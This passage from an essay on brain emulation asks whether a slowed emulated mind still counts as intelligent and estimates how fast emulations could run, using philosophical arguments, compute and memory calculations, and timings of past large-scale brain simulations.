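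Nobody can run Vinge's experiment, but the reasoning behind it is plausible. Extra speed lets a mind take more of the steps it can already take. If a dog cannot form the idea of a prime number, speeding up its mind will not help it do so. Wilks (2019) makes the related point in a Gresham College lecture that speed alone cannot be enough for superintelligence, since very fast arithmetical calculators have existed for decades.

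If speeding up a dog adds no insight because the steps stay the same, then slowing down a human removes none. Vinge mentions in an aside that a human equivalent might be built on weaker hardware if its builders accepted a being that was "literally slow". He calls this far-fetched because he expected the software to need many false starts and experiments, and so to arrive only after the hardware had become more powerful than a brain. He still describes the slow being as a human equivalent.

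An emulation might not be able to tell that it was slow. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether the inhabitants of a virtual world could feel an explosion of intelligence if everything in that world sped up uniformly. The same question applies to a uniform slowdown. If the emulation's virtual clocks, weather and colleagues all slow by the same factor k as its thoughts, no comparison it can make inside that world will reveal the slowdown.

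### Very slow rooms

One can argue that the quality of a mind comes down to its speed. A person with enough paper can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. So if a far superior mind ran as a program, a patient person could reproduce all its answers, and the superior mind would only be faster.

The weakness of this argument is that the patient person need not understand any of the answers. John Searle used the same point in his 1980 Chinese room argument. In it, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, and passes out replies that a Chinese speaker outside finds fluent. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

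If the rulebook in the Chinese room described a brain, and the person following it updated one neuron per second without sleeping, updating all 86 billion neurons once would take about 2,700 years. The feeling that nothing in the room understands Chinese may come partly from picturing one person shuffling paper, when a brain's processing is far larger in scale and usually much faster.

In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that a room can look empty of light, or of understanding, because the process inside it runs far outside the range in which people can recognise it. They imagined a man waving a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves, yet the room stays dark. This doesn't refute the theory, because the magnet moves only a few times a second, while visible light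 oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. The Churchlands also thought that a vast system of people wired together like a brain might amount to a slow but working brain.

Searle replied that the analogy fails. He argued that physics explains how electromagnetic waves cause the effects of light, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers that could produce meaning. He would make the same objection to a room that answered instantly. So although the room they discuss is very slow, neither Searle nor the Churchlands claim that its slowness would prevent it from having a mind.

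An observer may find it hard to believe that an emulation is intelligent when it takes an hour to say each word. Unlike the man with the magnet, though, the observer can record the emulation's speech and play it back k times faster. The conversation will then sound like one with the original person.

### Dennett on answering in time

In *Fast Thinking*, his reply to Searle, Daniel Dennett (1987) gives speed a larger role. He argues that intelligence is partly the ability to work out what is relevant in a changing environment soon enough to act on it. Brains evolved to control bodies, and a zebra that always recognised lions but took an hour to do it would be worse at this than one that was usually right within a second. It seems odd to call the slower zebra more intelligent.

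Time pressure also affects what kind of mind is worth having. In *A Route to Intelligence*, Dennett (2024) contrasts "bed-ridden" expert systems, which can wait for their questions, with robots that "have to act in real time in the real world". Such a robot cannot examine every consequence of every action, so it has to oversimplify and monitor itself as it does so. If much of human intelligence consists of knowing what to ignore, then time pressure helped to create it, and a definition of intelligence that omits time pressure leaves out what that ability is for.

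This is a good account of how brains came to be the way they are, but an emulation copies the finished brain, including the shortcuts that evolution and experience built into it under time pressure. It would still ignore irrelevant things as skilfully as the original brain did, even with weeks to spare.

Dennett's criterion also compares a mind with its surroundings and sets no absolute speed. An ordinary person would be helpless in a world where everything happened a thousand times faster. An emulation at k = 1,000 would be helpless in traffic but would cope normally in a virtual street slowed a thousandfold. Those who follow Dennett can fairly reply that the claim concerns human-level ability, and that humans use that ability in the physical world. By that standard, a slow emulation falls short wherever events happen too fast for it to respond.

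Slowness also affects whether anyone would notice the intelligence, because a slow mind gives observers little evidence of it in a short time. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, remark that it would be difficult to ascribe sentience to a being that took ages to respond, but that slow computation does not by itself imply a lack of consciousness.

### Constant and exponential slowdown

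A different challenge comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) grants that the difference between 10 and 20 seconds looks like a matter for engineers, but doubts that this is so obvious for the difference between 10 seconds and 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ seconds. Some things that a mind or machine can do "in principle" would take so long that the phrase means very little.

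One of his examples is the search for mathematical proofs. Anyone could find a proof that fits into 1,000 binary digits by checking all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, but the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before even a computer finished. With literally unlimited time, a dull but careful clerk could find every proof that a great mathematician could, so untimed ability would not distinguish between them.

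The remedy is to limit the time allowed, but to measure it as the mind experiences it. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable amount of time. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591. For an emulation, a reasonable time would be some number of subjective hours, or at most a subjective lifetime. Under this limit, the clerk fails to find the proof, the mathematician may succeed, and a slow emulation of the mathematician does as well as she does. The emulation also finds the multiplication easier than the factoring by the same margin as she does.

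Complexity theorists mostly care about how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, n. They call a method efficient if the number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. A slowdown multiplies the time for every task by the same number. If that number is 1,000, a method that took n² seconds takes 1,000n² seconds, which is still efficient by this definition.

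Suppose the original brain has time for a million steps of thought before a deadline. An emulation running 1,000 times slower (k = 1,000) has time for only a thousand. The largest problem each can finish depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest n for the original | Largest n for the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
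| n² | 1,000 | 31 |
| 2ⁿ | 19 | 9 |

Real thinking seldom follows such tidy formulas, but they suggest that a thousandfold slowdown does the most damage to long, straightforward work, such as reading through an archive. On exponential problems, where each added unit of size doubles the time needed, the largest problem the emulation can solve by a deadline is about ten units smaller than the largest the original brain can solve, since 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰. That gap stays the same however distant the deadline, and the original cannot get far with those problems either.

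An exponential slowdown would be much worse. Aaronson describes a lookup table that lists every possible conversation of up to 10²⁰ bits, together with what a certain person would say next. Because the table is finite, a computer could in principle use it to imitate the person, but the table would not fit in the observable universe. A sceptic could speculate that any program able to converse like a human needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson finds no compelling evidence for this and sees little hope of a proof either way.

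An emulation with a fixed k would refute the speculation. Each second of brain activity takes about the same amount of computing, so a conversation that lasts twice as long needs twice as much. Some critics of Searle go further and argue that a program this compact would have to contain concepts and a capacity for learning and reasoning, whereas a lookup table would not. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but takes no position on it. Šekrst and Skansi more boldly suggest that "fast and efficient computation" is a necessary condition for consciousness on some problems, and they treat the phrase as equivalent to polynomial growth. Speed and efficiency should be kept separate, however, because a slow emulation's computing is efficient in the complexity theorist's sense without being fast.

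A large enough constant factor can still make a mind too slow to be practical, even though the growth rate is unchanged. At k = 10¹⁵, one second of thought would take about 32 million years. Aaronson's view is that small gaps, such as the one between n and 2n steps, depend too much on the details of technology. That view applies best to modest values of k, where a better computer could remove the slowdown.

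### What each side can accept

A slow emulation would be as competent as its original but would do worse on timed tests. Someone who agrees with Vinge can accept that it would fail any test with an ordinary time limit, and someone who agrees with Dennett can accept that it would match the original on any untimed test, provided it received inputs at a pace it could follow.

The two would still disagree about which result should count as intelligence. Chalmers's measure does not settle this, because he judges intelligence by dispositions to behave, and a disposition to answer within ten seconds differs from a disposition to give the same answer after three hours. No experiment could settle it either, since both sides predict the same scores.

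## What sets the speed of an emulation

The slowdown factor k depends on how much computation a model needs for each second of brain activity and on how fast the computer is. Using a faster computer or a cruder model of the same brain lowers k.

### Demand divided by supply

Let D be the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute one second of brain activity, and let S be the number the computer completes in one second of outside time. One second of subjective time then takes D/S seconds of outside time, so

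k = D / S.

Writers usually give both the speed a model requires and the speed a computer sustains in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. If a model needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS to run in real time and the computer sustains 10¹⁵, the slowdown factor k is 1,000.

S has to be the speed the computer sustains on this program, which can be far below its peak. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report running a model with 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The 18,432 nodes they used (each node is in effect a separate computer) have a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, but the program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶, or about 1% of that. Dividing the demand by the peak would have underestimated k about ninetyfold.

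### Demand at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate D by multiplying the number of parts in the model, the operations each part needs per time step, and the number of steps per second. The last column below applies their totals to a machine that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOPS.

| Level of detail | Parts to update | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | Printed demand (FLOPS) | k at 10¹⁸ FLOPS |
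|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population model | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 0.001 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10¹⁶ compartments × 10² metabolites | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10,000,000 |

The number of steps per simulated second depends on the fastest events the model has to capture. Capturing the exact timing of spikes seems to require steps no longer than about a millisecond. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so models that include them need around 10,000 steps per simulated second. A model of individual channels and enzymes might need steps ten to a thousand times shorter than that.

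The Roadmap gives a total of 10¹⁸ for level 4, but the entries in that row multiply to 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹. The example machine would therefore run a level 4 emulation somewhere between real time and ten times slower. The error matters less than it would in a precise estimate, because Sandberg and Bostrom claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy and call their figures debatable.

At level 5, the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of compartments. Compartments have to be short enough that the voltage barely differs between neighbours, which in heavily branched cells means 10 micrometres or less. The number of compartments needed is roughly the number of synapses. About 10⁴ compartments in each of 10¹¹ neurons makes 10¹⁵ compartments, and the full product is 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²².

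This figure could also be ten times too high or too low. The Roadmap gives each compartment ten state variables, and counting those separately would raise the total to 10²³. It also labels the 10³ operations as per millisecond, though the calculation treats them as per step. If the label is right, the total falls to 10²¹. On the example machine, k could therefore be anything from 1,000 to 100,000.

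At k = 10,000, one second of thought takes 2 hours and 47 minutes, and a subjective day takes 27 years. At level 6, one second takes nearly four months. The Roadmap estimates that a model of individual molecules (level 10) would need 10⁴³ FLOPS, so one second of thought on the same machine would take more than twenty million times the age of the universe. Zanichelli and colleagues expect atom-by-atom simulation to help only indirectly, by supplying numbers for simpler models. Even on high-performance hardware, such simulations typically cover a few microseconds at most, while many ion channels operate over milliseconds or longer.

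The simulated body and surroundings add little to the computing needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOPS, less than a thousandth of the level 4 demand. A detailed body might add another hundred trillion. At k = 1,000, the slowed world would need a thousandth as much computing per second of outside time.

### Time steps and spikes

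The level 4 estimate assumes that every connection needs work at every step. A formula that Sandberg and Bostrom take from a 2007 review led by Brette counts neurons and spikes separately. In a time-stepped simulation, one second of brain activity costs about

cU·N/dt + cP·F·N·p.

The term cU·N/dt is the computation needed to update the neurons, where N is the number of neurons, dt is the length of a time step, and cU is the computation needed to update one neuron once. The term cP·F·N·p is the computation needed to deliver spikes. Each neuron fires F times a second and has p synapses, so the network makes F·N·p deliveries a second, each of which takes cP of computation.

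The Roadmap uses dt = 0.1 milliseconds, F = 1 spike per second and p = 10,000. Each neuron then needs 10,000 updates a second and accounts for 10,000 deliveries a second. The counts are equal, but Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a delivery takes less computation than an update, so updates make up most of the total. Halving the time step would double the computation for updates and leave deliveries unchanged. If the neurons fired five times a second on average, deliveries would take five times as much computation.

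An event-driven simulation has no fixed time step. The program keeps a queue of upcoming spikes, jumps from one to the next, and calculates in one go what the receiving neuron did in between. The cost is

(cU + cS + cQ)·F·N·p,

where cS is the cost of working out when a neuron will next fire and cQ is the cost of adding a spike to the queue and removing it. The time step has disappeared from the formula, but the saving may be small. A neuron with 10,000 synapses receives 10,000 spikes a second, one every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so it needs updating as often as before. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the two methods are about equally fast.

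Zanichelli and colleagues are much more optimistic and expect event-driven methods to cut the computing demand by a couple of orders of magnitude or more. The estimates differ mainly because they start from different baselines. Zanichelli and colleagues start from a time-stepped simulation that updates every neuron and synapse at every step. With 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 steps per second, that comes to 100 million synaptic updates per neuron per second. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it cuts this to 10,000. Brette's time-stepped formula already includes that saving, because it counts synaptic updates only when neurons fire.

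The same saving would greatly reduce the level 4 estimate. If each of the 10¹⁵ connections needs ten operations once a second, together they need 10¹⁶ operations a second. Updating 10¹¹ neurons a thousand times a second, at ten operations each, adds 10¹⁵. The total is then about 10¹⁶ FLOPS, a thousand times less than the row's entries imply. By this count, the example machine would run the emulation a hundred times faster than a living brain.

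The shortcut works only if a simple formula, such as one for smooth decay, describes what a synapse does between spikes. Neurons with detailed ion channels are hard to treat this way because their voltages change continuously. Some neurons also influence each other continuously through direct electrical connections called gap junctions. When a large network fires a lot, managing the queue can take up much of the computing time saved.

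### Memory and the links between processors

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected storing an emulation to be easier than running it in real time. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory and the links between processors, rather than processing power, were the main hardware limits on mammal-scale simulations.

Delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic but many memory accesses. When a neuron fires, the computer has to look up thousands of target neurons scattered across its memory and make a small change to each, so its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) identifies this combination of light computation and frequent, irregular memory access as a major obstacle to faster simulation.

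Memory therefore sets its own lower limit on k, equal to the bytes the program must move per second of brain activity divided by the bytes the memory can deliver per second. Suppose a model's state fills one petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) and the program reads all of it for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity. It must then move 10¹⁹ bytes per second of brain activity. The fast memory in the LineShine nodes that Feng and colleagues used can deliver about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ bytes per second in total, so k would be at least about 70 even if the arithmetic took no time. A program can move fewer bytes by reading only the synapses that spikes have reached, but those reads are irregular and rarely achieve the full bandwidth.

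The model also has to fit in the computer's memory. At level 4, the Roadmap allows eight bytes for each of 10¹⁵ connections, or 8 petabytes. At level 5, it allows one byte for each of 10¹⁶ state variables, or 10 petabytes. El Capitan, among the most powerful supercomputers in 2024, had about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Each extra byte per synapse adds a petabyte, so detailed models of learning need a lot of memory. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing a synapse's strength, and storing one byte for each at every synapse would take 200 petabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that a handful of variables per synapse will be enough.

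Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes just to hold their whole-brain model in memory. To save memory, their program doesn't store individual synapses. Each time a neuron fires, it regenerates the same connections from a random-number seed. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original.

An emulation could not generate its synapses as needed, because they would come from a scan instead of a random-number generator and would change as it learned. The program would have to store each of them. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar objection to a 2005 simulation that had as many neurons as a human brain but generated its wiring as needed.

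The links between nodes cause a different delay. A neuron's targets may be on thousands of other processors, and the messages that carry its spikes are small. The average message in the LineShine run held 357 bytes, but network links typically approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. If sent separately, such messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity.

Feng and colleagues bundled messages heading in the same direction. They also made use of the time that real nerve signals take to travel. The average spike in their model was due to arrive about 76 time steps after it was sent, so the network could carry it while the processors computed other things. Together, these changes made the program 59% to 262% faster than with a standard communication method.

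Adding nodes speeds up an emulation only up to a point. When Feng and colleagues went from 4,608 nodes to 18,432, the whole-brain model kept 94% of the ideal speed-up. A half-sized model kept 93% at 9,216 nodes but only 71% at 18,432, because each node had too little computation to fill the time its messages took.

This limit makes the hundredfold speed calculated above look unrealistic on such a machine. At k = 0.01, the machine would have to finish each one-millisecond time step in ten microseconds. A message takes about one microsecond to make one hop between LineShine nodes, so there would be time for only a few hops per step, and all the computing would have to fit in the same ten microseconds.

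Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures showing that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and link bandwidth 1.4-fold. Engineers call the resulting bottleneck the memory wall. Because of it, a machine with ten times the FLOPS may reduce k by much less than a factor of ten.

### Estimates for mouse and human brains

Zanichelli and colleagues work out the hardware needed for two simplified kinds of brain model. One uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" point neurons, whose voltage rises with input, drains away over time and resets after each spike. The other divides each neuron into five compartments and uses equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to describe how ion channels produce a spike. In the second kind, synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly with use.

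They conclude that a fairly small cluster of GPUs (graphics processors, the chips used for most AI) could run a mouse brain. A human brain would need a very large cluster, comparable to Colossus, the 100,000-GPU system built by the AI company xAI. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives these rough totals, without separating the two kinds of model:

| Brain | Memory | Computing demand |
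|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1–2 terabytes | 5–10 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS |
| Human | 1–3 petabytes | about 10¹⁹ FLOPS |

In theory, Colossus could reach about 10²⁰ FLOPS using 16-bit numbers, the low-precision format assumed in the full report's estimates. At that speed, it would run the human model ten times faster than real time. If it achieved 1% of its peak, as the LineShine run did, it would run the model ten times slower than real time. Whether this emulation is faster or slower than a person therefore depends on the program's efficiency. One human-scale model ran 120 times slower than real time on about 14,000 GPUs. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons attributes this slowness to the connections between the GPUs.

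The estimates are rough. Schons estimates that emulating a neuron and its synapses usually takes 1 to 10 million operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that is roughly 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOPS, at most a tenth of the website's total for a human brain.

The Roadmap's level 5 estimate is a thousand times higher than the website's figure. Much of the gap arises because the Roadmap assumes about 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five. Zanichelli and colleagues think five would probably capture the computing that neurons do in their branches, but they warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds or more, with the computing required rising in proportion. Both of their models also leave out neuromodulation, the brain's support cells and long-term plasticity. A copy that could learn as a person does would need more computing, but nobody knows how much.

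Matching what a brain can do may take far less computing than copying how it works. Joe Carlsmith studied that question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The 10¹⁵ figure is 10,000 times lower than the website's estimate for a human emulation.

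Human-level ability requires the right software. AI developers use training to obtain programs they don't know how to write directly, and training itself takes a lot of computing. An emulation gets its program from a brain scan, but it has to reproduce biological detail that a program designed only to do the same tasks might not need.

### Speed from simpler neurons

In 1952, working out a single spike with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. A spike lasts only a few milliseconds, so the calculation ran millions of times slower than real time, even for one small piece of one neuron. The equations still require more computation than simpler models. Sandberg and Bostrom include a 2004 comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who counted the operations each model requires and the features of real neurons it can reproduce.

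| Neuron model | Operations per millisecond | Biological features reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 3 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 21 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 19 |

Izhikevich's own model uses two variables, one for voltage and one for how the cell recovers after firing. He derived it from the Hodgkin-Huxley equations by studying how a neuron switches between resting and different patterns of firing, and keeping only what was needed to reproduce those switches. The model has no ion channels, but it can still produce steady firing, bursts and other patterns with about a ninetieth of the computation the Hodgkin-Huxley equations need.

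A whole network would gain less than that, because the counts leave out synapses and the neuron's branches. Suppose each neuron accounts for 10,000 spike deliveries a second, and each delivery takes ten operations. The synapses then need 100,000 operations a second per neuron with either neuron model. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron adds 1.2 million, for a total of 1.3 million, while an Izhikevich neuron adds 13,000, for a total of 113,000. The Izhikevich network therefore needs about one-eleventh as much computing, but k may fall by less than a factor of 11 if fetching synapses from memory limits the speed.

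The count of 13 operations also depends on fairly coarse time steps. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the Izhikevich model's behaviour can change with the step length, and that an accurate run may need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond. At the upper end, the model would have no advantage over Hodgkin-Huxley.

Merging compartments saves more computation. Simulating one compartment takes about as much as simulating a whole point neuron, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a fully divided neuron needs 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Modellers could go further and replace whole groups of neurons with their average activity, as at level 3. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) recommends reduced models partly because fitting a model to a particular person means running it repeatedly with different settings, and spike-by-spike simulations take too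 much computation for that. Each of these simplifications could also leave the emulation without some of the original's abilities.

### Brain-like chips

Neuromorphic chips address the memory problem by keeping data close to where it is used, whereas a conventional computer has to bring it to the processor from separate memory chips. A neuromorphic chip has many small cores, each of which handles its own neurons and synapses and does most of its work only when a spike arrives. FLOPS are therefore a poor measure of such a machine. Its k depends more on how many spikes the model sends per second of brain activity, compared with how many the chips can deliver per second of outside time.

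IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, held 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories, holds over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 Hala Points would have enough neurons for a human brain, but the system has only about 110 synapses per neuron, whereas human neurons have thousands. Matching the 100 trillion synapses in Feng and colleagues' model would take nearly 800 Hala Points. Spikes would still have to travel between the machines, and the links could again become the bottleneck.

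Neuromorphic chips also work best with simple neuron models that change mainly when a spike arrives, while Hodgkin-Huxley neurons need constant updating. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* describes a compromise that runs on a programmable processor called an IPU, which has a lot of memory beside each core. A core can reach its own memory in a short, constant time even when the access pattern is irregular, and programmers have more freedom to choose the neuron's equations.

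## How fast brain simulations have run so far

No human emulation exists, so every measured slowdown factor comes from simulating a network that resembles part of a brain or matches a brain in size. Researchers time how long a computer takes to simulate a given period of the network's activity. In 1992, for example, an IBM 3090 took 325 minutes to simulate 1.5 seconds of activity in 1,200 model neurons, so k was 13,000. Simulator developers call k the real-time factor.

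Sandberg and Bostrom collected the runs up to 2007 in the table below. The later ones come from the accounts discussed in this section.

| Year | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | IBM 3090 | 1,200 | 70,000 | 19 compartments | 13,000 |
| 2000 | Cray, 128 processors | 244,000 | Not given | 1 to 4,500 compartments | 4,500 |
| 2005 | Cluster of 27 processors | 100 billion | 1 quadrillion | Point | 4.2 million |
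| 2006 | IBM Blue Gene | 22 million | 11 billion | 6 compartments | 5,942 |
| 2007 | IBM Blue Gene/L, 4,096 processors | 8 million | 50 billion | Point, with plasticity | 10 |
| 2007 | Dell cluster, 512 processors | 1.6 million | 200 billion | Simplified units, with learning | 11 |
| 2007 | Sun cluster | 12,500 | 16 million | Point | 2 |
| 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | About 120 |
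| 2025 | 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | 15 |
| 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | At most 32 |
| 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Not reported |

### Runs before 2008

The 2000 run, by a group led by Howell, simulated part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Each of the model's 16 Purkinje cells, which have large branching trees, had 4,500 compartments, while each of the 244,000 tiny granule cells had one. The Cray ran it at k = 4,500. The group also ran a smaller version, with one Purkinje cell and 60,000 granule cells, on a single workstation at k = 79,200. The Cray therefore handled about four times as many cells and still ran nearly 18 times faster.

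Two runs on IBM's Blue Gene machines show why comparing k across different kinds of neuron is misleading. In 2006, Djurfeldt's group ran 22 million neurons at k = 5,942, so one second of activity took an hour and 39 minutes. A year later, Frye's group ran 8 million neurons at k = 10. Better technology probably explains little of this almost 600-fold difference in speed. Djurfeldt's neurons had six compartments each, while Frye's were point neurons much like Izhikevich's, which the program updated in coarse one-millisecond steps.

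The largest slowdown in the table comes from a run Izhikevich made in 2005. He simulated 100 billion point neurons with a quadrillion synapses, at least as many as a human brain has, on 27 ordinary processors. One second of activity took about 50 days. The large k reflects the small machine as much as the model. If the work had divided perfectly among 27,000 such processors, k would have been about 4,200 instead of 4.2 million.

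### Networks the size of a human brain

Two later runs reached human scale on far larger machines. Feng and colleagues recount that in 2024 a team led by Lu ran a "Digital Brain" of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. Its size and hardware match those of the human-scale run mentioned earlier, which took about two minutes to simulate one second of activity (k = 120). That run was 35,000 times faster than Izhikevich's, but its network had about a twentieth as many synapses, and its machine had some 500 times as many processors, each much more powerful than his.

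The Digital Brain had about 560 synapses per neuron instead of thousands. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) add in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the Digital Brain's software doesn't store information about individual synapses, which an emulation's software would have to do.

The LineShine run of 2026 had twice as many synapses, but no measured slowdown is available for it. Feng and colleagues report that the main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but not how much activity it simulated. At the sustained speed they report, the machine did roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time. Calculating k from this would require the number of operations per second of simulated activity, which a timed run should provide.

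The Japanese research institute RIKEN has also used its supercomputer Fugaku for what it calls a "Human Whole-Brain Simulation" of about 86 billion neurons. The institute presented the work on panels at Expo 2025 in Osaka, but its description of the exhibit does not include the simulation's speed.

The next candidate is JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany. Golosio and colleagues calculate that it could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in the human cortex, with each synapse stored individually. Their largest actual run had 230 million neurons, on 1,024 GPUs of another machine. To estimate what larger networks would need, they had four GPUs each build its share of the full network, and measured the memory and time this took. No neurons fire in this test, so it gives no information about k.

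In January 2026, Futurism reported that a Jülich team led by Markus Diesmann, one of Golosio's co-authors, planned to combine models of smaller brain regions into a simulation on JUPITER at the scale of the whole human brain. No slowdown factor from it has been published.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The most detailed of the large runs simulated a mouse cortex. The Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced it in November 2025. The simulation had over 9 million neurons in 86 connected regions, and it modeled each neuron as a tree of compartments with its own flows of ions. Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute researcher who worked on it, told GeekWire that it had "hundreds of compartments per neuron" and took at most 32 seconds to compute one second of activity.

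Djurfeldt's 2006 run is the closest earlier match to the mouse simulation because its neurons also had compartments, about 130 million in all. If the mouse neurons averaged 300 each (these accounts don't give the exact number), the mouse model had about 2.7 billion, or 20 times as many, and it ran 186 times faster. Fugaku therefore did nearly 4,000 times as much simulation work, measured in compartments, per second of wall-clock time as the Blue Gene did. The comparison is loose because the equations inside each compartment may differ, but such differences are too small to account for the gain over those 19 years.

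The run also allows a rough check on the Roadmap's estimate of how much computing detailed neurons need. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated performance of 7.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the mouse simulation, less than 2% of the speed the Allen Institute gives for Fugaku as a whole. If that figure applies to the run with k = 32, each second of activity took about

7.3 × 10¹⁵ × 32 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations,

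or 26 billion per neuron. With 300 compartments per neuron, that is nearly 90 million operations per compartment. The level 5 estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom comes to 10 million. The measured figure is about nine times higher, so it suggests that the estimate was somewhat optimistic but of roughly the right size.

The model's builders worked from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections instead of a connectome, so the institute's description of it as a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex" is generous. The simulated cortex was in a resting state. A news report, *Fugaku Supercomputer Powers Detailed Mouse Brain Simulation*, says the model also lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input.

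### What the large networks leave out

The LineShine model shows how far a network can match a human brain in size without copying one. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and assigned neurons to each in proportion to its grey matter, which they estimated from MRI scans. They based the probability of a connection between any two blocks on scans that track how water diffuses along nerve fibres.

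The average block of cortex held nearly 900,000 neurons, so the scans could not show which neuron connected to which. The program chose the connections at random within these constraints and drew their strengths and delays from normal distributions. Two people with similar scans would therefore yield much the same model, even if their memories were entirely different.

Feng and colleagues also kept the synapses fixed, because they think biologists don't yet know enough to set the rules of plasticity across a whole brain. Each neuron received spikes from other neurons and random pulses that stood in for background activity. The results they show are patterns of firing. In a sample of 5,638 neurons from a region that processes touch, excitatory neurons fired more steadily in the normal version than in one built to imitate epilepsy. That comparison suits a model meant for studying brain disorders,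 but it doesn't test whether the model can think.

None of the large networks in the table produced anything like human behaviour. Frye's run included a rule that adjusted each synapse according to the timing of spikes, so its connections could change with activity. But a learning rule provides no knowledge without experience, and at k = 10 even an hour of experience would have taken ten hours to compute.

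A k of 120 for 86 billion neurons therefore measures the computing needed to simulate one second of activity in a network of that size and type, not the speed of a human mind. The network could not have answered a question even if it had run in real time. According to Futurism, the computational neuroscientist Thomas Nowotny also distinguishes a simulation "of the size of a brain" from a simulation of the brain.

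Zanichelli and colleagues describe the human-scale GPU runs as feasibility studies with simplified biophysics, and the runs are good evidence when treated as such. Most of their omissions, such as missing synapses and the lack of learning, make the measured k lower than an emulation's would be on the same machine. One simplification, connecting neurons at random, has the opposite effect. Real neurons connect mostly to near neighbours, and Golosio and colleagues expect that programs could use this to run realistic networks faster than random ones. This would first require good ways to place neighbouring neurons on the same or nearby processors.

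### One circuit on six machines

The fairest comparison of speeds uses a small network that many groups have run. Potjans and Diesmann designed it to represent the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, using connection statistics from rats and cats. It has about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses. Groups that use it as a benchmark must represent each synapse individually and show that the neurons' firing rates, correlations and intervals between spikes are correct, so they can't gain speed by simplifying the model.

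*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* lists the best reported result for each kind of hardware and adds its own result. The FPGAs in the table are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task.

| Year | Hardware | k | Time to compute one hour of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine, 12 boards | 1.00 | 60 minutes |
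| 2022 | Conventional processors, 2 nodes | 0.53 | 32 minutes |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 graphics card | 0.27 | 16 minutes |
| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 | 3 minutes |
| 2024 | One FPGA | 0.79 | 47 minutes |
| 2026 | Four IPUs | 0.044 | 2 minutes 38 seconds |

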